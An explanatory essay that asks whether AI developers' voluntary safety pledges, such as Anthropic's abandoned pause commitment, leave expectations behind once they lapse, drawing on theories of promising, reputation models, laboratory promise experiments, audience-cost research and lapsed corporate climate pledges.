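# Whether voluntary AI safety commitments create expectations that outlast their formal status

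## What a voluntary commitment is and how it can lose its standing

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public statements in which AI developers set out what they will or will not do to limit the technology's risks, although no law requires them to. Some companies write them on their own initiative, others at a government's request, and several have since withdrawn or rewritten theirs. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outran safety research, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Critics continued to invoke the pledge. One of them, in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

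A *voluntary commitment* is a public statement, not required by law, of what an organisation will or will not do. It has *formal status* for as long as the organisation declares it to be in force. Anthropic's pause pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company first published in September 2023. The RSP is a *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. The pledge lost its formal status when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Whether the company still owed anyone anything is less clear, and depends partly on whether it had made a promise.

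### Promise, intention and forecast

David Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines someone who has hired a bus to take a group to an anti-war demonstration and wants to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. The friend might predict that he will come, while admitting that Saturday's newspapers could change his mind. He then owes the organiser sincerity, reasonable grounds for the prediction, and a warning if he won't be coming. He owes the same if he announces that he has decided to come. If he promises to come, a timely warning is no longer enough, and he has to turn up.

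Companies rarely write "we promise", and "will" can introduce a forecast, an intention or a promise. Owens admits that it is hard to say exactly when an expression of intention amounts to a promise. He borrows a case from the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which a man sells a house, keeps the vacant lot next door and tells the buyer he intends to build his own home there. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who puts a petrol station on it. Owens thinks the seller need not have wronged the buyer, provided he was sincere and reasonable and made no promise, but grants that the buyer may insist that, in those circumstances, the seller was binding himself. Corporate pledges often lead to similar disputes, in which the company says it sincerely held the intention and its listeners reply that it spoke in order to settle their doubts.

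A speaker can avoid the ambiguity by adding "but I'm not promising." The speaker then has no duty to perform, and on Owens's account the stated intention may be just as reliable. Adding "but don't count on it" to a forecast, by contrast, only makes the forecast weaker. Companies use two kinds of clause that are similar to "but I'm not promising" but not quite the same. An *escape clause* lets a company depart from a commitment under stated conditions, but the company is still obliged to perform when those conditions do not hold. An *amendment clause* lets a company rewrite the commitment itself. A company with such a clause, as Anthropic had, can argue that it only ever committed to following whichever version of its policy was current. That argument is weaker if its staff were meanwhile telling people that the policy bound the company.

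What the staff said matters because it can create an *implied promise*, a commitment that nobody stated outright but that listeners reasonably infer from words or conduct. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah held that a person makes a valid promise whenever others can reasonably take his behavior as showing an intention to bind himself. Owens disagrees. He describes a man who goes through what he believes is a wedding rehearsal, with a former girlfriend standing in for his fiancée, but the ceremony is real. The man appeared to make a vow, yet surely he need not give up marrying the woman he loves. The example is persuasive mainly because the man was not careless, as Owens partly concedes. A company is in a rather different position if it has time to draft its policy carefully, learns how people understand it and does not correct that understanding.

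*Reliance* is a decision someone makes because they trust a commitment, such as taking a job, investing, or dropping a demand for regulation. It often accompanies a promise, but people also rely on forecasts, and a promise can matter to someone who does nothing differently because of it. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (Pomona College, 2023) summarises T. M. Scanlon's story of the guilty secret, in which a man asks an acquaintance to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The man would have acted no differently without the promise, but the acquaintance would still wrong him by telling the story.

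### Predictive and normative expectations

A *predictive expectation* is a belief that someone will do something, while a *normative expectation* is a belief that they owe it to others to do it. "People expected Anthropic to pause" can mean either. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann called the predictive kind "cognitive" and devoted a section of *A Sociological Theory of Law* (2014, first published in German in 1972) to the two kinds.

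Luhmann (2008) distinguished the two by whether people learn from disappointment. His 1992 lecture, *Are There Still Indispensable Norms in Our Society?*, described norms as "contra-factual expectations", which people hold even when others frustrate them. Someone who believes that a company will pause has to give up that belief on reading that it will not, but someone who believes that the company owes the public a pause learns from the same news only that the company is about to default. Nothing in the company's behaviour can refute the second belief, though its holder may abandon it for other reasons, for instance because the company's excuse seems good or the pledge has come to look unwise.

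For Luhmann, such expectations are social facts, which an observer can establish from what people communicate. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri goes further and asks when they govern behaviour. In *The Rules We Live By*, she counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know it exists and prefer to follow it, provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Her normative expectation is thus held by the person subject to the norm, who believes that others think she has an obligation. For a company, it would be the company's belief that its critics think it has an obligation, not the critics' own expectation.

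This definition has two consequences for lapsed pledges. First, a rule can remain a norm while nobody follows it, because the people who would follow it under the right conditions are still there. Second, normative expectations alone do not ensure that people conform. Bicchieri illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets nothing. A narrowly self-interested player likes lone defection best, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and lone cooperation least. A player who follows a cooperative norm likes mutual cooperation best but still ranks lone cooperation last, so she defects once she stops expecting the other player to cooperate.

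An Anthropic executive gave a similar reason for dropping the pledge, if cooperating means holding back a risky model. The executive told TIME, in remarks that Semafor quotes, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". A company that followed a norm and was disappointed when others did not could say that sincerely, but so could a company that had only ever cared about its lead. We can't tell from the remarks alone which was the case.

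### Why a promise obliges, and what a change of mind does to it

Bicchieri (2014) writes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that social norms often make people feel they almost have a right to others' compliance, though she finds no deeper basis for this feeling than long habit. AI companies' pledges are too recent for habit to explain much. If people think a company owes it to them to keep its pledge, the more likely reason is that they think it made a promise. Philosophers disagree about why promises create obligations.

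Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, divides accounts of the obligation to keep a promise into two kinds. Some explain it by a duty to follow the rules of a social practice, others by the wrong done to the person whose expectations the promisor disappoints. His own account is of the second kind and rests on Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces. Suppose that A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X unless B agrees otherwise. A knows that B wants this assurance, acts in order to give it, and has good reason to think that he has succeeded. B knows all of this about A, A intends B to know it and knows that B does, and B knows that A has this intention and knowledge. Then A must do X, unless B releases him or he has a special justification for not doing it.

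Under Principle F, a company cannot end its commitment just by announcing a change of mind. It needs either consent or a special justification, and pressure from competitors is a poor justification if the company could foresee it when it gave the assurance. Scanlon's weaker principles against misleading people, as Pomona College notes, allow a person to give a warning or pay compensation instead of doing what they said they would, but Principle F does not. A speaker can avoid Principle F by warning at the outset that he may change his mind, so whether it applies to a commitment with an amendment clause depends largely on how plainly the clause gave that warning.

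The expectation account has known weaknesses. It looks circular. When A makes B a promise, B trusts A because A has an obligation, and A has the obligation because B trusts him. Owens objects that a confident forecast serves the listener's interest in knowing the future as well as a promise does, so this interest cannot explain why only the promise creates an obligation. Scanlon himself describes a profligate pal who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep another. If obligation depends on expectation, the pal seems to owe nothing. Applied to companies, this would mean that the firm with the worst record of keeping commitments is the freest to break new ones.

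John Rawls held that the obligation to keep a promise comes from the practice of promising. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, the central rule of this practice is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X unless certain excusing conditions obtain. A mere change of mind cannot be an excuse, or the rule would have no point. If the practice is just, a person who has willingly used it for his own ends must in fairness do his part, and one who reneges is a free-rider. Scanlon objects that a broken promise seems to injure the person who received it rather than everyone who uses the practice. This objection has less force for public pledges, because breaking one can injure the practice itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, charged Anthropic with making future trust and coordination harder, between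 AI companies and governments as well as with Anthropic itself. Rawls's account is difficult to apply to corporate pledges because nobody has settled the rules for making them, and if firms generally understand that they may revise a policy at will, then revising one breaks no rule.

Joseph Raz and Owens think that a promise gives the person who receives it authority over what the promisor must do. Raz thinks the power to bind oneself is valuable because it makes cooperation and trust possible, though he adds that the power needs a somewhat different justification when institutions hold it, which matters for companies. Owens holds that people want the right to decide what another person does, and want it for its own sake. If I promise you a lift home, you decide whether I must drive, even if I have since learned that the walk would do you good. If I change my mind, I can only ask you to release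 me. Your right also survives if you lose all confidence in me, because it never depended on your believing that I would drive. Of the three accounts, this one gives the strongest support to a normative expectation that outlasts its pledge.

Most theories of promising require somebody to accept a promise, or at least not to reject it, but a pledge addressed to the public has no obvious person who could accept it or release the pledger from it. Employees who joined because of the pledge, or a government that asked for it, fit that role better. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but maintained that it had broken promises on which people relied. If he had understood the pledge as a forecast, he would have had no complaint after the warning. Economists have run laboratory experiments to find out which motive keeps people to their word.

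### Soft law and the loss of formal status

Lawyers use the term *soft law* for texts that set standards of conduct without legally binding anyone. The term comes from international law, where states sometimes prefer a declaration to a treaty because they can agree on it sooner and leave it more easily. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, was not a treaty, yet later treaties took over much of its content. Industry codes and guidelines for multinational companies are also soft law, and frontier safety frameworks arguably are too. Soft law can acquire legal effects when parties write it into a contract, a court consults it to decide what a careful company would have done, or a legislature copies it into a statute. Some lawyers reject the term because they think a rule either binds or does not. That is a fair point about legal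 force, but companies have other reasons to fear dropping a commitment. A *quasi-binding* commitment has no legal force of its own, but abandoning it would still harm whoever made it.

A pledge's formal status is separate from its legal force. A pledge can lose its formal status in four ways: its maker withdraws it, its government sponsor leaves office, its term ends, or a new text replaces it. A withdrawal usually comes with a date and a stated reason, but when a sponsor leaves office there may be neither. The White House gathered safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, under a president whose term ended in January 2025. The standing of those commitments then became doubtful without any company having to announce anything. On the authority account, the sponsor's departure would release the companies only if they had made their promises to the sponsor alone. When a pledge's term ends,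 a company that did what it promised in time owes nothing further, but one that did not has broken its pledge, even if it calls the pledge expired.

Replacement is the hardest to judge, because the document keeps its title while its content changes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a mixed case. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and recast some demanding security measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It did not weaken any mitigations it already had in place, and it added regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it described as non-binding. Anthropic thus withdrew one pledge and replaced the document that contained it, so whether "the RSP" survived depends on which part is meant.

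### What may persist afterwards

People who say a lapsed pledge still matters may mean any of three things. The *expectation* persists if people still think the maker is obliged to do what it pledged. The *pressure* persists if someone can still penalize the maker for departing from the pledge, and tries to. For example, employees may resign, customers may leave, a plaintiff may cite the old text in court, or the maker may suffer an *audience cost*, the loss of approval or trust from publicly going back on one's word. The *conduct* persists if the maker keeps doing what it pledged.

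Each of these can occur without the others. Critics with no vote, contract or money at stake may firmly expect a company to keep its pledge but put no real pressure on it. A litigant who never believed in a pledge can still use it against the company that made it. Conduct is the easiest to misread, since a company may do what it once pledged for unrelated reasons. In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The old policy had covered training as well as release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic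 was taking towards them. This suggests that the company had at least one motive besides the abandoned pledge.

Five questions help to keep the outcomes apart in any particular case:

1. What did the maker write, including any escape clause or amendment clause?
2. Who expected what of the maker, and was the expectation predictive or normative?
3. How did the commitment lose its standing?
4. Who pressed the maker afterwards, and by what means?
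5. What did the maker then do, and does another cause explain it?

Whether an old commitment explains a company's restraint is seldom certain, because nobody can observe the same company without its pledge. Companies that never made the pledge offer a rough comparison. If they hold back in the same way at the same time, a new law, a shared fear or a change in the market is the better explanation. The case for the old commitment is stronger if only the company that made it holds back, and does so to its own disadvantage, though a company cautious enough to make such a pledge might have held back anyway.

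## Why promises are kept when nobody can enforce them

Dropping a voluntary safety pledge breaks no law, so a company that keeps one must have some other reason. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, name two motives that work without outside enforcement. A party may fear losing future business if it breaks its word, or it may feel morally bound to keep it. Economists can describe the fear of losing business with a short formula. To study the moral motive, they have run experiments among anonymous strangers, where someone who breaks a promise loses nothing later on.

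### The reputation model

Suppose a company has pledged to hold back any product that fails a safety test, and customers pay more for its products because they trust the pledge. Let G be the one-time gain from dropping the pledge, such as the profit from releasing a product that failed. Let L be the amount the company then loses every later year because people no longer trust it. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the value the company puts on a dollar next year relative to a dollar today. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar in two years is worth 81 cents.

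The lost trust costs the company δL next year, δ²L the year after, and so on. If trust never returns, these amounts add up to δL/(1 − δ). A company that cares only about money therefore keeps its pledge if

G ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

In an invented example where G is $30 million, L is $5 million a year and δ is 0.9, the lost trust is worth 0.9 × 5/0.1, or $45 million. That is more than G, so the company keeps its pledge. It would keep it for any δ of at least G/(G + L), which here is 30/35, or about 0.86.

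A race between companies can reverse this result. It may make being first more valuable, which raises G. It can also lower δ, which reflects both the company's patience and the chance that there will be a next period. A company that expects a single winner to take the market within a few years has little use for trust that would benefit it in ten.

Poor detection has a similar effect. If outsiders discover the breach only with probability p, the expected loss falls to pδL/(1 − δ), so in the example the company keeps its pledge only if p is at least two thirds. Delay also reduces the expected loss, because a loss that starts later counts for less. The table changes one assumption of the example at a time, and all its figures are invented.

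| Case | Gain from dropping the pledge | Present value of lost trust | Does the company keep the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $30m | $45m | Yes |
| A race doubles the gain | $60m | $45m | No |
| A race lowers δ to 0.8 | $30m | $20m | No |
| Outsiders have a one-in-two chance of finding out | $30m | $22.5m | No |
| The loss starts four years later | $30m | $29.5m | No |
| Customers forgive after five years of losses | $30m | $18.4m | No |

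The original example makes the strong assumption that trust never comes back. L also depends on what other companies do. If every competitor has dropped a similar pledge, customers who care about safety have no better alternative, and L may be close to zero even if they are all angry.

Some pledges are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone can see that a company has released a product, but few people outside it can see whether it first ran the tests it had promised. A company that openly withdraws a pledge can't hide the fact, so p, the probability that outsiders find out, rises to 1. The company may still be better off if people think better of an open withdrawal than of a hidden breach, because L, the loss it suffers when they find out, is then smaller.

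Formal status is not in the formula. It matters only through L, and people may react differently to a withdrawal. A customer who thinks the company was always entitled to amend its policy may keep trusting it, while one who thinks it made a promise may not. A company can thus still lose by abandoning a pledge it has declared void. In this model, however, it mainly loses people's confidence in its next pledge, which is a predictive expectation. Someone who thinks the company still owes them the old pledge but would buy its products anyway adds nothing to L.

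### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed a game in which reputation could play no part. If player A stays out, both players get $5. If A goes in, player B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gives B $10, and gives A $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. The players are anonymous and play once. An A who gets nothing never learns whether B refused to roll or rolled a one.

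Both players could expect $10 if they cooperated, but a selfish B would never roll, and an A who foresaw this would stay out. Letting B send A a message first should make no difference to selfish players. Charness and Dufwenberg tested this with 230 pairs of participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Without messages, 44 percent of Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a note, 67 percent did. In a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out, notes from B raised the share from 25 to 49 percent. Notes from A to B did not help.

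The content of the notes seems to have mattered. Across both versions, 79 percent of the Bs who wrote a promise or statement of intent chose to roll, compared with 33 percent of those who could have written one but did not. Part of that gap may exist because Bs who already meant to roll had no reason not to say so. But that cannot explain why more Bs rolled overall when they could write notes.

Being watched by the experimenters does not seem to explain why the participants kept their promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun with a double-blind procedure, meant to remove this influence, and its data were statistically indistinguishable from the original data. The promises did have to be in the participants' own words, though. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let B send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did when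 they could send no messages at all. If the same holds for companies, a firm that signs a statement somebody else drafted may feel less bound than one that wrote its own policy. Neither experiment tested this, and a company has reasons to take its signature seriously that an anonymous student lacks.

Charness and Dufwenberg explained their results by *guilt aversion*, the wish not to let other people down. Let τ (tau) be B's estimate of the probability that A assigns to B rolling. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so B believes that A expects 10τ dollars and will be disappointed by that amount if B doesn't roll. Let γ (gamma) measure how much each dollar of A's disappointment bothers B. Not rolling is then worth 14 − 10γτ to B, and rolling is worth 10, so he rolls if γτ is greater than 0.4. If γ is 0.5, B rolls only if he thinks A puts the chance above 80 percent.

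On this account, a promise works only because it raises A's expectation, B knows this, and B would feel guilty about disappointing A. The participants' guesses fit this account. In the version with a $5 outside payment and notes from B, the Bs who rolled guessed on average that the As who had gone in expected 73 percent of Bs to roll, while the Bs who did not roll guessed 45 percent.

### Whether the promise or the expectation binds

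The same guesses would also fit a different account. A person who keeps promises for their own sake may assume that others can tell, and so may report that they trust him. His belief about their expectations would then result from his decision, not cause it. Charness and Dufwenberg doubted that people simply dislike lying, partly because Bs with similar beliefs rolled about as often whether they or the As had written the notes. But that comparison relies on the reported beliefs, so it does not settle whether the belief or the decision came first.

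Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation it raised. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs by computer, and 79 percent of the messages contained a promise to roll. The computer then made one member of each pair the "dictator", who alone decided whether to roll, for the same amounts as before but in euros. Half of the dictators were then given a new partner. These dictators knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had been told in the earlier chat, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched.

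A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect money whether or not the dictator had made the promise. The dictators understood this. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who had promised and stayed with their partner put the partner's expectation at 0.80 on average, and those who had promised and then met someone else's promisee put it at 0.76, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet 73 percent of the first group rolled, compared with 54 percent of the second. When dictators who had promised met a new partner who held no promise from anybody, almost the same share rolled, 52 percent.

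Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, not merely to avoid disappointing others. He distinguished guilt about not doing what others think one will do from guilt about not doing what one should, which is close to the distinction between predictive and normative expectations. The effect was moderate. About half of the dictators rolled even for people they had promised nothing, and having made the promise themselves raised that share by about 19 percentage points.

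Vanberg's result gives some reason to doubt that a pledge will be kept after the people who made it leave. A chief executive who takes over a company inherits the expectations her predecessor raised, much as the switched dictators did. She may regard the pledge as the company's promise and therefore hers to keep, or as someone else's. We cannot tell from the experiment which view she would take, because the students in Jena shared no organisation that could have made another person's promise theirs.

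Ederer and Stremitzer raised a different objection. Vanberg had switched partners, so the dictator faced someone whose expectations came from another person's promise. He had shown that people do not feel bound by such expectations, but they might still feel bound by expectations they had created themselves.

To test this, Ederer and Stremitzer kept the promise fixed and varied the expectation in an experiment with 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. A dictator sent her partner a message, and the partner chose whether to take part. If he did, both learned whether a random device would give the dictator a five-in-six or a one-in-six chance of being able to pay him. The dictator then decided how much she would pay if she could. She could give him up to $12, which would cost her up to $4. She had written her message before anyone knew which device they would get, so her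 promise was the same in both cases, but her partner had much less reason to expect money with the unreliable device.

Dictators who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. Among dictators who had sent a message without a promise, or no message at all, the difference was smaller and could have been chance. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that people dislike disappointing others only when they have made them a promise. This would explain why Vanberg's switched dictators ignored their new partners' expectations.

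The evidence that a promise is needed is weaker than the evidence that expectations matter. In a direct comparison, the device made significantly more difference after a promise than after silence, but not significantly more than after a message without a promise. The students also chose for themselves whether to promise, and those who did may already have cared more about other people's expectations, as Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge. Each dictator decided for both devices, which might have led her to treat them differently, but Ederer and Stremitzer cite a study by Mischkowski and colleagues that found similar results when each participant faced only one of the two situations.

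The disagreement matters for lapsed pledges because each view gives a company a different way to escape its obligation. If only expectations bind, a company can free itself by lowering them. If it hints for a year that the policy is under review, few people will still expect performance when it drops the pledge. If only the promise binds, hinting doesn't release the company, but it owes performance only to those it made the promise to, even if outsiders still expect it. Ederer and Stremitzer think people who received a promise can strengthen its hold by reminding the promisor that they are still counting on it, and they recommend this to promisees who have no better way to make someone perform.

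Expectations had a small effect on how much promisors gave. Dictators who had promised believed that their partners expected about $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one, a drop of more than 80 percent, but they gave only about 8 percent less with the unreliable device. Some of what they gave was ordinary generosity, since dictators who had promised nothing also gave, though roughly $2 less.

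These experiments are limited in two ways as evidence about expectations that outlast a pledge. They all measured predictive expectations, and nobody asked the partners what they thought they were owed. The dictators also had no way to send a second message saying that circumstances had changed and the promise was withdrawn, as a company does when it rewrites its policy. The unreliable device lowered expectations through bad luck, and partners may react differently when they get less because the promisor changed her mind.

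### Leaders who back down

Political scientists have studied public reversals more directly, mostly in foreign policy. James Fearon introduced the idea of audience costs in 1994, arguing that citizens punish a government that breaks an international commitment. If so, a leader's public threat to a foreign government is credible because backing down would hurt him with his own citizens. A company that withdraws a pledge may similarly lose the approval of people to whom it had promised nothing.

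Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) points out that leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making empty threats. Historians therefore mostly observe cases in which the leader expected a light penalty. Similarly, companies that would suffer most from breaking a pledge may refuse to make one, or may keep it, so the pledges that companies abandon are probably less damaging to break than most.

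Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem with survey experiments. Respondents read about a foreign crisis in which the American president either stayed out from the start or threatened to use force and then stayed out. The outcome was the same, so any difference in approval was due to the empty threat. Tomz found that respondents approved less of a president who had backed down, across a wide range of conditions, and that the drop in approval was larger when the president had escalated further first.

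In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager objected that Tomz had not compared the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. Trager measured approval of the president after every outcome, including war. A president who would lose ten points of approval by backing down and twenty by fighting still has good reason to back down. Companies face a similar choice. Customers or investors may dislike a broken pledge but dislike a delayed product even more, in which case the audience cost is real but does not make the company keep its pledge.

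Audiences may also be glad when a leader backs down. Duck of Minerva gives the example of North Korea. Most Americans would prefer to avoid conflict with a nuclear-armed state, so a president who threatened one and then backed down would not look incompetent to them. They could fault him only for being inconsistent, and in historical cases dovish publics do not seem to have punished leaders just for failing to carry out a threat. By the same reasoning, a company that drops a pledge its customers never liked has less to fear from them.

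Many safety pledges also differ from threats to use force because the company promises *not* to do something. *Backing out or Backing In?* tested both kinds of commitment in a survey experiment. Presidents lost substantial support if they threatened to intervene and then stayed out, and also if they promised to stay out and then intervened. The penalty for abandoning a threat was larger. On this evidence, an audience would punish a company that released a risky product after pledging not to, but perhaps less than Tomz's results suggest. A pledge to spend money on safety research is more like a threat, since the company breaks it by failing to act.

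The penalty also depends on the reason the leader gives. In a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), a president who cited new information when backing down lost less approval than one who gave no such justification. Bearce and Cook (2015) count this study and Tomz's among recent tests of how individual citizens react to broken commitments, and call the results somewhat mixed.

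New information may help for either of two reasons. Respondents may infer that the president is competent and that his next threat will be as serious as his last, so their predictions about him hardly change. Or they may still think he ought to have kept his word but accept that he had an excuse. The difference matters for a company that changes its mind more than once, because a good excuse works each time, but a reputation for reliability probably does not survive several reversals, however well explained.

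In the reputation model, a justification lowers L. If it reduced the yearly loss in the invented example from $5 million to $3 million, the lost trust would be worth $27 million, less than the $30 million gain, and the company would drop its pledge. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe any change of mind as a response to new facts, which outsiders often cannot check. This explanation is more convincing when the facts bear on whether the pledged action is still a good idea, such as evidence that a danger is smaller than people feared, than when they show only that keeping the pledge has become expensive. Anthropic pointed to its competitors when it dropped its pause commitment, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that was new information.

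### From students and presidents to companies

The laboratory studies show that people keep promises to strangers even when they gain nothing by it, and that they do not do so out of fear for their reputation. The studies do not show how strong this moral motive is, and none of them tested promises made by a company. If we add the motive to the reputation model as an amount M, the promisor keeps her word when G is no more than δL/(1 − δ) + M. In the laboratory, L was zero and keeping a promise cost $4 or €4 each time, so a student who kept one had an M of at least that amount. Nobody raised the cost to find out when students would stop keeping their promises, and for a company the cost may run to billions.

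It is also unclear whose M would count. A board decides as a group, its members owe duties to shareholders, and each can reason that the others would have gone ahead anyway. The people who personally told recruits or customers that a policy was binding are much closer to Vanberg's promisors. If his result carries over, they should feel bound to the particular people they told. The first resistance to dropping a pledge might then come from the company's own staff, even if the board feels no guilt.

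Ederer and Stremitzer expected expectations to have only a small effect among their students, who were anonymous and hardly interacted, and thought that people who knew each other well might care more. An executive who has assured a regulator or a colleague in person is less anonymous than any of these students. But she also has lawyers, colleagues and a written commitment with an amendment clause to reassure her that she never promised anything. The students' promises were a line or two long and had no such clause, and Ederer and Stremitzer noted that none were conditional.

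Another problem with surveys about presidents is that respondents can disapprove without giving anything up. A customer who wants to punish a company has to find another supplier, and an employee may have to give up a salary. The public also can't vote out a company's leaders as it can a president or his party. Average opinion may therefore be a poor guide to L. Ten researchers whom a company cannot replace can hurt it more by leaving than a million people who disapprove and do nothing. Admirers of the company may also be slow to blame it, although *Is There a Trump Effect?* summarizes earlier research on leaders as showing that people of all parties disapprove of those who put the country's credibility at risk.

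Survey respondents also know exactly what the leader said and then did, because the experimenter tells them. Outside a survey, people depend on the press. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that audience costs require a free press, since the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. A free press can readily report that a company has deleted a sentence from a published policy, but it has more difficulty reporting a skipped internal test unless an employee or the company discloses it.

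## Corporate climate pledges that lapsed or were withdrawn

Thousands of companies have pledged to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, and enough of those pledges have ended for researchers to tally their outcomes. Unlike the students in the laboratory studies, these companies made their pledges publicly and had substantial money at stake. An emissions target is also easier to judge than most safety commitments because it specifies a number and a date.

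### Targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) studied 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. The targets came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys companies yearly about their emissions. To leave out minor goals, the study kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80 percent of the emissions from either a company's own operations or the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

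Jiang and colleagues counted a target as met if the company told CDP it had met it, and as missed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short. They classed a target as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having met it but kept answering CDP's survey.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies with a press release on the outcome | Companies with news coverage of the outcome |
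|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's abstract gives the share of companies that missed their targets as 9 percent.) For every company that reported a miss, three to four let their targets lapse without saying so. The true number of lapses is probably higher, because a company that met one target and dropped another was counted as having met its target.

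Finnair is an example of a *silent lapse*, in which a company stops mentioning a pledge without withdrawing it. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year came. It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

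Some companies that dropped a target had replaced it with a more ambitious one, so not every disappearance hid a failure. For targets set as a fixed amount of emissions, Jiang and colleagues calculated the outcome from the companies' later figures and found that 63 percent of these companies would have missed their targets. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020.

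Even the companies that reported a miss to CDP seldom drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 companies. Of those reports, 26 acknowledged the miss, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed".

The researchers then looked for penalties. They checked share prices and trading volumes in the days around CDP's release of the results to investors in October 2021, the publication of the company's own report, and any news story. They also compared companies that had missed their targets with companies that had met them, before and after the results came out, on environmental proposals from shareholders (for American companies only), the tone of press coverage, and environmental scores from the rating providers MSCI and Asset4. They found no statistically significant penalty on any of these measures. Only 88 companies had missed their targets,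 so the study could have failed to detect a small penalty.

Companies did benefit from announcing a target, as their press coverage became more favourable in the long run and both providers raised their environmental scores. Share prices did not respond significantly to the announcements either, so the imbalance was in how journalists and raters responded. Investors seem to have paid little attention when targets were announced or when they ended.

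Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the lack of a penalty. Investors might have reacted earlier, to progress reports, or have forgiven companies with ambitious targets or businesses disrupted by the pandemic. Emissions might also have been unimportant in some industries. None of these explained the result, though MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

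### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a better case for studying how people react when a company openly abandons its pledge, which silent lapses cannot show. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks under the finance initiative of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP FI), according to Climate Action's *UNEP-FI announces launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 43 major banks*. Mark Carney, then a UN climate envoy and now Canada's prime minister, helped to set it up. Terra Daily reports that its membership peaked at nearly 150.

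Each bank's chief executive signed UNEP FI's *Commitment Statement* (2021). It committed the banks to bringing the emissions from their lending and investment into line with net zero by 2050, setting targets for 2030 or sooner, and sending UNEP FI an annual progress report for review. A bank could depart from the detailed guidelines if it gave reasons ("comply or explain"). In the closing sentence, the banks said they were acting "with the expectation that governments will follow through on their own commitments". That sentence does not specify what a bank may do if governments fail to follow through, so it falls short of an escape clause.

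From the start, campaigners thought the pledge was too loose. BankTrack complained that the banks had given themselves 18 months to set targets and had not explicitly committed to start cutting their fossil fuel finance immediately. About ten months after the launch, two other groups reported that members were still financing fossil fuels on a scale that seemed inconsistent with net zero. UNEP FI, the alliance's convenor, replied that it was too early to speak of a breach, but that members "will be obligated" to set and achieve their 2030 targets. Telling critics that the banks had a duty to meet their targets encouraged a normative expectation as well as a predictive one.

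Goldman Sachs left a global climate alliance for banks on 6 December 2024. Some Republican politicians had suggested that membership could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Jakarta Post's *Goldman Sachs quits global climate coalition for banks* (2024) reports that the bank gave no explicit reason but said it had "the capabilities to achieve our goals" and was focused on regulators' rising standards. An unnamed source in American Banker's *Goldman Sachs exits climate alliance for banks* said the main motive was the need to comply with mandatory reporting rules. Wells Fargo left two weeks later without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Says It’s Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024).

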